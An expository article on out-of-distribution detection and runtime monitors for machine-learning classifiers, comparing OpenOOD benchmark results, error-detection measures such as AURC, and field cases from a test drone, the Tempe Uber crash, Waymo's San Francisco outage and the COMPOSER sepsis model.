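OpenOOD is a shared collection of datasets and code for testing how well methods separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, used it to compare nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, the thousand-class version of ImageNet, and on three smaller datasets. They wanted a common test because earlier results were hard to compare. They reviewed the set-ups of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of OOD datasets.

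Some of the older test sets were also faulty. Liang and colleagues tested ODIN partly on resized copies of two photograph collections, and the resizing left obvious artefacts that make the images easy to detect. Other OOD sets contained pictures of classes that the classifier knew. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues excluded 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene collection Places365. ODIN and Mahalanobis distance had been tuned on the test sets. To prevent this, OpenOOD supplies separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that don't appear in the test. In its first version, however, the outliers supplied for training shared classes with the OOD test images.

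The table gives AUROCs for some of the detectors. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three small networks, and the ImageNet-1K figures come from one ready-made network, ResNet-50. ReAct clips unusually large features before the network computes its logits. ASH removes most of a late layer's activations and adjusts the rest.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
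|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
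| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method did best on every measure. ASH was the best of these on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10, while nearest-neighbour distance did well on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain softmax on near OOD images for ImageNet-1K. On three of the four measures, ODIN did worse than the softmax score it was meant to improve on. On near OOD images for ImageNet-1K, ASH beat the softmax baseline by only 0.022 and ranked more than one in five pairs incorrectly.

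For the CIFAR sets, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets by content, counting pictures of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its OOD datasets by how badly detectors did on them. Near OOD images are therefore harder on ImageNet-1K partly by construction. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted by content, the softmax score did slightly better on near images (0.803) than on far ones (0.778).

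Detection performance depended on the classifier as well as the score. ASH and ReAct did much worse on vision transformers than on ResNet-50, while relative Mahalanobis distance did better. Training ResNet-50 on distorted mixtures of its images, a method called AugMix, raised ASH's near AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822, the highest in the study for ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached 0.883 on near images but only 0.814 on far ones. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the training outliers, which resembled one of the near test sets.

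They also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which adds images under covariate shift to the ID side. These images show ImageNet classes with blur, noise or other corruption, as paintings or toys, or in newly collected photographs. A good detector should accept them all and still flag new classes. Most detectors' near AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10%, and the softmax score's fell from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, which groups the classes into broader categories, lost the least, falling from 0.729 to 0.662.

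Zhang and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, because a person would still call a blurred dog a dog. But the classifier's accuracy on the enlarged ID set was 54.35%, down from 76.18%, so it mislabelled nearly half of the images that a detector was supposed to accept. Flagging a blurred dog labelled "cat" lowered a detector's score. Part of the drop in detectors' scores may therefore come from flagging misclassified images, which a safety engineer would want, and a separation test can't be used to distinguish that part from the rest.

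### Counting the errors

Testing how well a detector separates ID from OOD inputs can differ greatly from testing how well it finds the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier receives 900 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs. The OOD inputs include sketches of known classes as well as pictures of new ones, so the classifier gets some of them right. A perfect OOD detector accepts every ID input and flags every OOD input, including those the classifier gets right.

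| | Right answers | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, accepted | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| OOD, flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The detector has an AUROC of 1 in a separation test. It catches 60 of the 105 errors but also discards 40 right answers, which lowers the error rate among accepted answers from 10.5% to 5%. A detector that ranked every wrong answer above every right one could catch 100 of the 105 errors by flagging the same number of inputs.

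The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends on how common OOD inputs are. If $\pi$ is their share of all inputs, and $e_{\text{out}}$ and $e_{\text{in}}$ are the classifier's error rates on OOD and ID inputs, then

$$\text{share of errors caught} = \frac{\pi\, e_{\text{out}}}{\pi\, e_{\text{out}} + (1-\pi)\, e_{\text{in}}}$$

With the error rates above, 60% and 5%, the detector catches 92% of errors when half of the inputs are OOD, 57% when a tenth are, and 11% when a hundredth are. Whoever assembles a test set chooses $\pi$, usually without thinking about it, and that choice can make OOD detection seem to provide almost all of safety or almost none.

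Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tried this with real classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They study runtime monitors, which are programs that run alongside a network and reject its unsafe outputs. They call the error test "out-of-model-scope" detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. They used classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and paired each dataset with nine OOD sets: three of new classes, three of brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three of images altered to fool the network. They tested each pairing with two network designs, for a total of 54 scenarios.

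In each scenario they simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true labels. Even in tests with new classes, where the classifier is wrong by definition, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because the classifier also got some ordinary images wrong. On altered images, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. It would catch a smaller share of errors in use if new classes were rare. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers was wrong on 6.3% of ordinary images. By the formula above, a perfect detector would catch 94% of that classifier's errors if half the images showed new classes, but only 14% if one in a hundred did.

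Guérin and colleagues also object that there is no clear point at which images become OOD. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. After the first step, the images already differ from the training set, but the classifier still labels most of them correctly. A separation test needs a cut-off somewhere on this scale, but an error test doesn't, because each of the classifier's answers can be checked against a known label.

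They then ran six detectors through both tests and compared them in pairs, and the rankings differed between the tests. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and flags anything that falls outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead on OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see in the error test. These comparisons used the best possible threshold for each detector, so they show how well the scores could work under ideal settings.

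If a monitor is meant to catch a classifier's errors, it makes sense to fit it only to training images that the classifier gets right. Designers usually fit it to all of them. One of the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these were outliers that stretched the boxes used by the Outside-the-Box monitor. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with hardly any loss of precision.

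Other researchers who work on runtime monitors also make this argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, regardless of the input's distribution. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study on camera-based landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

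### The risk-coverage curve

The count above used a single threshold, but researchers can judge a score over all thresholds by plotting a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In that count, the perfect OOD detector lowers coverage from 100% to 90% and risk from 10.5% to 5%.

To draw the curve, rank the answers from most to least confident, accept them one at a time and work out the risk after each. The average height of the curve is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. Here are three invented systems that each give ten answers:

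| System | Errors at ranks | Risk at 50% coverage | Risk at 100% coverage | AURC | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 and 10 | 0% | 20% | 3.1% | 1.00 |
| B | 4 and 8 | 20% | 20% | 14.3% | 0.56 |
| C | 6 | 0% | 10% | 6.5% | 0.56 |

Systems A and B have the same classifier accuracy, but A has a lower AURC because its confidence score ranks both of its errors last. Systems B and C rank their errors about equally badly, but C has less than half the AURC because it makes fewer errors.

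Researchers disagree about whether that last property is a strength. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend AURC because it measures silent failures, the wrong answers that get through, and users benefit equally whether the classifier avoids one or the detector catches it. AUROC can mislead when a method changes the classifier. For example, ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates the probability of the true class, had ranked errors better on the CIFAR sets than a dropout method, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. But the dropout method also made the classifier more accurate, and on ordinary CIFAR-100 images it had the better AURC, 6.7% against 7.3% for ConfidNet.

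*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) avoids risk-coverage curves because they reflect the classifier's accuracy as well as the quality of its confidence scores, which is why Jaeger and colleagues like them. An ensemble is usually more accurate than one network, so its curve is lower even if its confidence scores are no better at finding errors. AURC is therefore useful for choosing a whole system, while AUROC is more informative for choosing a confidence score for a classifier that is already in place.

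### Plain softmax against its successors

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields using the same error test. The images included camera-trap photos of animals, tissue slides, everyday objects, small photographs and house numbers. They tested on ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. The table shows some of their results, all given as AURCs, for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

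| Test | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, ordinary images | 0.19% | 0.35% | 0.47% |
| Everyday objects, new subtypes of known classes | 10.5% | 12.0% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| House numbers, with some digits left out of training | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-100 images as OOD | 5.3% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

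The softmax score, either plain or averaged over dropout runs, was the best or close to it on ordinary images and under covariate shift. Scores designed for OOD detection did better mainly on new classes that look nothing like the known ones. The ranking of the scores reverses between the top and bottom rows of the table, and Mahalanobis distance would be the best choice based on the bottom test alone.

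Even that lead comes from a test that favoured the OOD detectors. For new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ID images that the classifier got wrong, so that the result would reflect the new classes alone. Detectors were therefore not penalised for accepting ordinary errors. This is a fair way to isolate one source of failure, but a classifier in use would still make ordinary errors.

The group found a bug that may have caused earlier studies to understate softmax's performance. When a network is very confident, its largest probability can be so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, giving all such images the same score. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of images in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949 without any change to the network. This gain is larger than many that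 researchers have reported for new methods.

Bernhardt and colleagues similarly found that none of the nine confidence scores they tested on medical images consistently beat plain softmax. The scores included ensembles, dropout, ConfidNet and two based on distances between feature vectors. The six tasks covered colon tissue, kidney cells, organs in CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The researchers used no OOD datasets, reasoning that most of what a hospital system receives is ordinary, though the colon slides used for testing came from different clinical centres than those used for training. One distance score, TrustScore, did well on some tasks but much worse on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes less cleanly.

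Softmax beat the alternatives but still wasn't good at detecting errors. AUROCs were above 0.75 on every task, much better than guessing. But when Bernhardt and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of correct answers, a very high share of errors also got through on most tasks.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many popular OOD detection methods make it harder to find misclassified images. They attribute this to the methods lowering confidence in correct answers on ordinary images, which brings it closer to the confidence in wrong answers. The energy score also doesn't flag images that look equally like a cat and a dog.

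### The case for a separate OOD test

Bernhardt and colleagues accept that better OOD detection doesn't carry over to finding errors on ordinary images. They conclude that the two tasks complement each other and that researchers should test each separately.

The cause of an error affects how to fix it. If a cat-dog classifier is uncertain about a blurred cat, a second photograph may help. Another photograph won't help with an airplane, because neither class is correct, so someone has to add a class or keep airplane images out of the system. An error detector that flags both cases doesn't distinguish between them.

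OOD labels also stay the same when the classifier changes. In an error test, each retrained network makes different mistakes, so the labels change and detectors are harder to compare over the years. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and they accept that outlier labels suit problems such as anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier whose errors can be counted. An engineer may also want to reject unfamiliar inputs on principle. A hospital, for example, might reject scans from a scanner that nobody has validated. Under such a policy, losing the 40 correct answers in the worked count would be an accepted consequence.

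These arguments justify measuring OOD detection, but not presenting the result as evidence that the detector will catch a classifier's errors. Many of the papers present it that way in their introductions.

### Scoring both tasks together

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, March 2026) proposed keeping both kinds of score and testing them as one system, an idea it calls double scoring. The system accepts an answer only if the input passes an OOD threshold and the prediction passes a confidence threshold. A mistake is either a wrong answer on an ID image or any answer on an OOD image.

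One of their two measures, DS-F1, balances precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, against recall, the share of ID inputs that the system accepts and gets right. It is the highest value over all pairs of thresholds of

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right ID answers accepted}}{\text{all inputs accepted} + \text{all ID inputs}}$$

In the worked example, accepting everything gives a DS-F1 of $2\times855/(1000+900) = 0.90$, and the perfect OOD detector gives $2\times855/(900+900) = 0.95$. Adding a confidence threshold that removes 30 of the 45 remaining errors, along with 20 right answers, gives $2\times835/(850+900) = 0.954$. DS-F1 barely changes even though errors fall by two thirds, so it is an insensitive measure of safety. It also counts all 40 right answers on OOD inputs as mistakes if the system accepts them. That makes no difference in the paper's own tests, whose OOD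 sets contain only new classes, but it would matter for sketches or blurred photographs.

The other measure, DS-AURC, is the area under the risk-coverage curve when the system uses the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. Coverage is the share of ID images accepted. The results below use OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K datasets and are the newest in this line of work. DINOv3 is a large vision transformer. SURE+ is the group's own training recipe, which uses several kinds of altered training images and averages the network's weights.

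| Network | OOD images | Softmax alone | Softmax with ReAct | Softmax with Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | Near | 24.1% | 23.9% | 22.6% |
| DeiT-B | Far | 9.8% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| DINOv3, standard training | Near | 16.8% | 14.6% | 15.5% |
| DINOv3, standard training | Far | 4.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| DINOv3, SURE+ | Near | 15.6% | 14.5% | 15.5% |
| DINOv3, SURE+ | Far | 3.8% | 3.2% | 3.4% |

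On DeiT-B, adding Mahalanobis distance cut DS-AURC by about 20% for far OOD images and 6% for near ones. Li, Sha and colleagues conclude that OOD scores help a lot with far images and only marginally with near ones. The contrast is weaker on DINOv3, where ReAct cut DS-AURC by 18% for far images and 13% for near ones. Switching from DeiT-B to DINOv3 reduced DS-AURC more than adding any second score did. The SURE+ training recipe did best on most measures, but not all. On near images, DINOv3 trained with PixMix instead and scored with Mahalanobis distance had a DS-AURC of 14.0%.

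Double scoring can't do worse than single scoring on these measures, because a system can always set one threshold so low that everything passes. Only the size of the improvement is therefore informative. The comparison between training methods is more revealing. A small network trained on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, would look better than one with standard training if accuracy and OOD detection were reported separately. It was slightly more accurate (77.8% against 77.3%) and better at telling handwritten digits from CIFAR-100 images. But its DS-AURC with softmax alone was worse on near OOD images (25.8% against 20.2%), because its confidence scores were worse at identifying its own errors.

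All these figures depend on which images are used. SSB-hard, one of the near OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, has 49,000 images, while OpenOOD uses 45,000 ID test images. More than half the images in that mixture are OOD, a share that few working classifiers face. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so it can't predict how many errors or false alarms a user will see. Benchmarks also count a missed pneumonia and a mislabelled terrier as equally bad, and they test still images one at a time, whereas a car's camera may record the same unfamiliar object for several seconds. On ResNet-50, some of the detectors in OpenOOD took orders of magnitude longer than plain softmax, which may rule them out for a system that has to react at once.

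Developers also have to set a working system's thresholds before they know what inputs it will receive. Li, Sha and colleagues tested this situation with a CIFAR-100 classifier. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, then replaced it with handwritten digits.

| Score | F1 with thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 | F1 with the best thresholds for the digits |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | 0.244 | 0.272 |
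| ReAct only | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| Both | 0.260 | 0.319 |

Using both scores was still the best choice after the switch, by 0.011. But choosing thresholds on the wrong OOD images made the combined system worse by 0.059, about five times what it had gained from the extra score.

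## Evidence from vehicles, aircraft and hospitals

An out-of-distribution detector only produces a score. To use it for safety, engineers also need a threshold that turns the score into an alarm, a fallback action to follow the alarm, and a person or simpler program that can take over. Together with the detector, these make up a runtime monitor. Laboratory tests mostly cover the score and the threshold, but a correct alarm helps prevent an accident only if a person or program responds to it.

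*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on machine-learning accidents, set two goals for a model that receives data from a new distribution. The model should often perform well anyway, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. The paper's examples include a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap, and a classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no human looks at the case. The paper also warns that a safety check may "fail silently" if it relies on a trained network. This risk applies to any OOD detector that uses a classifier's features.

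In a passage about robots that learn by trial and error, the same paper describes some difficulties with having the robot ask a human. The robot may ask too often or need an answer too quickly, and it needs something safe to do while it waits.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has turned the proposal into a list of objectives for companies that want approval for machine learning in aviation. Its 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The guidance relies on an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a machine-learning component is designed to work, such as a range of altitudes.

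Under EASA's objectives, a company should design its system to monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution. If the permitted altitudes run from 20 to 50 metres but nearly all the training images came from 40 metres, a flight at 21 metres is within the range but unusual for the distribution. The system should also indicate its confidence in each output and check that both this confidence and its performance stay within specified levels. EASA thus treats an unusual input and a low-confidence output as separate conditions and asks for a check on each. The system should record the results so that investigators can reconstruct an accident and designers can notice when inputs drift away from their original assumptions. These objectives don't set a maximum rate of false alarms.

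EASA describes the 2024 document as a first set of objectives and not yet definitive guidance. In November 2025, it published a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).

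For medical devices, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have published a method for spotting unusual scans and gradual drift (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*). The paper is research and places no requirements on manufacturers.

### A drone above a landing pad

A group at the German Aerospace Center built a monitor with EASA's objectives in mind and tested it in flight on a six-rotor drone, which stood in for an air taxi (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*). A neural network searched the camera images for people on the ground, because an air taxi must not land on anyone. The tests used mannequins in place of people.

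The ODD monitor checked that the drone was inside a permitted area, between 20 and 50 metres up, and flying at no more than 10 metres per second, with its camera within 10 degrees of vertical. The OOD monitor reduced each image to four numbers, for brightness, saturation, contrast and the amount of edges, and measured their Mahalanobis distance from the training images. A software switch marked the network's output as trustworthy only if both checks passed. Otherwise a warning light was to come on, and a pilot watching the same video would decide what to do.

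The group made twelve flights, several of them deliberately too high, too low, too fast or with the camera tilted. They then labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand:

| Images | Share of detections that were correct | Share of mannequins found |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Removing the images from outside the operational design domain (ODD) clearly helped, and it required only readings of altitude, speed and angle. But the network still missed 13% of the mannequins under the conditions it was designed for, and no check on altitude or speed can catch those errors.

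To test the OOD monitor, the group stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens for one flight. Brightness, saturation and contrast hardly changed, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the clear images. The monitor could therefore detect this fault easily, though the test covered only one kind of damage.

According to Torens and colleagues, a stricter threshold removes more bad images but more often leaves the landing system without a usable answer. A drone can hover and look again, so a false alarm does little harm as long as the drone has battery power or another place to land. The monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot, so the flights didn't test whether the handover to a pilot would have worked.

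### Rare inputs and false alarms

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Its FPR95 is 5%, which is better than most detectors achieve on benchmarks. In a million inputs, it flags 950 of the 1,000 OOD inputs and 49,950 of the 999,000 ID inputs. Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, about 1.9%, are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $t$ the share of OOD inputs flagged and $f$ the share of ID inputs flagged, then

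$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same detector gives very different results as OOD inputs become rarer:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | True alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
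| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |

If 1 in 1,000 inputs is OOD and half of the alarms are to be true, the detector can flag only about 0.095% of ID inputs, a fiftieth as many, while still catching 95% of OOD inputs.

Checking an input several times can reduce false alarms. If the monitor raises an alarm only after three flags in a row, and the three results are independent, it raises an alarm for $0.95^3$, or 86%, of OOD inputs and $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%, of ID inputs. About 87% of alarms are then true. The real improvement would be much smaller, because successive camera frames show nearly the same scene, and a monitor that wrongly flags one frame will probably flag the next two as well.

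A 1.9% share of true alarms can be acceptable, depending on the fallback. If the vehicle only slows slightly, passengers may not notice fifty false alarms for each true one, but if it stops in traffic, false alarms become dangerous. The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the detector, and an adversary who chooses the inputs can defeat these scores.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit by street lights, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

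The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path, according to the board's findings (reported in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*). Its label for her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The board's report links these changes to the failure to predict her path, and adds that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Uber’s Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash*, 2019). The system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely (WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*).

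People often cross roads away from crosswalks, so the situation was unusual mainly in relation to the system's design. The case doesn't fit the pattern of a confident error well either. These accounts don't include the probabilities behind each label, but a label that keeps changing is a sign of uncertainty, like the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

The fallback failed most clearly. For 4.4 seconds, the system tracked an object ahead that it couldn't classify consistently, but this uncertainty didn't make the car slow down in time. One of its labels was "unknown object", roughly what an OOD detector would have reported. The human fallback failed too, because the operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. A better OOD score would have made little difference unless the designers had also linked it to the brakes or to an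 alert that the operator couldn't miss.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city and at one point affected 130,000 customers. Waymo's driverless taxis responded cautiously by stopping in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, and this blocked traffic (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

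Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms the mechanism. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they may sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Many sent requests at about the same time, which created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and had the cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves.

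The cars had a rule for dark traffic lights, so a dark light was not an unforeseen input, but they met an unusual number at once. In Waymo's account, the cars that waited were the ones that had asked for help, so this was not a confident error. The weak part was the fallback, which worked for a few cars at a time but couldn't cope with a large share of the fleet.

Suppose five people answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer ten a minute. On a normal day four requests arrive each minute, and the cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises the rate to fifteen, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 10 minutes to reach the front of the queue. An average false-alarm rate does not capture this risk, because alarms with a shared cause arrive together.

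A commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre at Stanford University, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that it is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can act more decisively. This makes sense, since a dark signal is much less surprising when the car has information that the whole district has lost power. But removing checks also removes chances to catch wrong decisions. Waymo hasn't said how often its staff overruled a car, how many requests they received or what triggers one, so outsiders can't judge how much safety the checks provided. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie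 Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

### A sepsis alarm that can abstain

The best evidence from hospitals concerns COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments from two US healthcare systems.

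COMPOSER first converts a patient's measurements, and when staff took them, into a feature vector. It compares this vector with stored examples from patients with and without sepsis. If the vector doesn't resemble them closely enough, the system outputs "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. Otherwise a second network estimates the risk of sepsis. A case can be indeterminate because measurements are missing or because the hospital that supplied the training data rarely saw similar patients.

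The system repeats this throughout a patient's stay. It made more than six million predictions, and declared about 20% indeterminate for patients without sepsis and about 8% for patients with it. The designers could adjust the two rates separately, so an "indeterminate" result depends partly on how unusual the data were and partly on how much the designers wanted to avoid missing sepsis. In the median group of patients, the system rejected every prediction around the onset of illness for 1.1% of those with sepsis.

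COMPOSER can reject a fifth of all predictions because it raises no alarm when it does so, and the patient receives ordinary care. An alarm for each rejection would overwhelm a ward. The monitor therefore reduces the number of alarms, whereas Waymo's checks gave its staff more work. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one isn't obvious. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that a patient with many missing measurements might get more laboratory tests.

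In the intensive care unit of the second healthcare system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler network that used the same measurements. In a 20-bed unit, that is slightly less than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the emergency department, the rates were 0.038 for COMPOSER and 0.172 for the simpler network.

These reductions of 85.5% and 77.9% are hard to reconcile with the small rise in the share of alarms that were correct, from 23.0% to 24.3% in intensive care and from 13.0% to 13.4% in the emergency department. If both networks had caught the same number of sepsis cases, an 85.5% cut in false alarms should have raised the intensive care figure from 23.0% to about 67%. The paper's two measures presumably count alarms differently. The simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's method for handling missing data, so the comparison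 doesn't isolate the effect of the OOD monitor.

Doctors at the University of California San Diego later began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where it sent alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The system produced an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. In just over half of them, the nurse replied that they would notify a doctor immediately.

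After COMPOSER's launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends had predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER, so the researchers estimate a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.5. However, the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The death rate fell significantly at one of the two hospitals and did not change significantly at the other.

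The researchers didn't randomise patients or measure harm to people without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. The study is good evidence that a hospital can run a system with an OOD monitor and may save lives with it. But it can't show how many of those lives depended on the monitor, because the researchers tested COMPOSER's prediction network, OOD monitor and alerts to nurses only as a package.

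### Errors that nobody reports

Investigators studied the Tempe crash because a woman died, and the public learned of Waymo's backlog because the cars blocked streets where people could film them. Confident errors with no visible consequences usually go unreported. So do cases where a monitor works, such as when a car slows down for good reason and then drives on.

Incident reports are a poor guide to how many errors out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs cause, because people may be more likely to report errors that look bizarre. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 errors in a year, 100 on OOD inputs and 900 on ordinary ones, and people report half of the errors on OOD inputs but only 5% of the others. The reports would then include 50 errors on OOD inputs and 45 on ordinary ones, so OOD inputs would seem to cause more than half of all errors when they cause only a tenth. Reports could also understate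 the share of errors caused by OOD inputs, if nobody recognises that those inputs were unusual.

EASA's recording objectives would help, because they cover routine operation as well as accidents. But a log of inputs and outputs doesn't include the correct answers, so someone has to supply them. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulated trial of AI monitoring at two clinical sites, notes that supplying them continuously is often impractical in hospitals. Checking a random sample takes less work, as Torens and colleagues did with their 587 images. The sample has to include cases that the monitor accepted, because a team that reviews only the alarms will miss confident errors that didn't trigger one.

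## How hallucination detectors work

A hallucination detector has to score each new answer without a correct answer to compare it with, although reviewers can grade a sample afterwards. Detectors use four kinds of evidence: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, agreement among several answers to the same question, the model's internal activations, and outside sources. Researchers mostly report AUROC, which here is the share of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the detector rates the wrong answer as more likely to be a hallucination.

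### Token probability and perplexity

The cheapest detectors just average the probabilities of an answer's tokens. The usual average is perplexity. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity is 1 when every token has a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall. It weights all tokens equally, although often only one or two state the fact. Suppose a ten-token sentence names a capital city, and the model gives the city a probability of 0.2 and the nine other tokens 0.95 each. The sentence's perplexity is 1.23, compared with 1.25 for a sentence with ten tokens at 0.8 each. The first sentence therefore looks slightly more reliable, even though the model gave its city a low probability.

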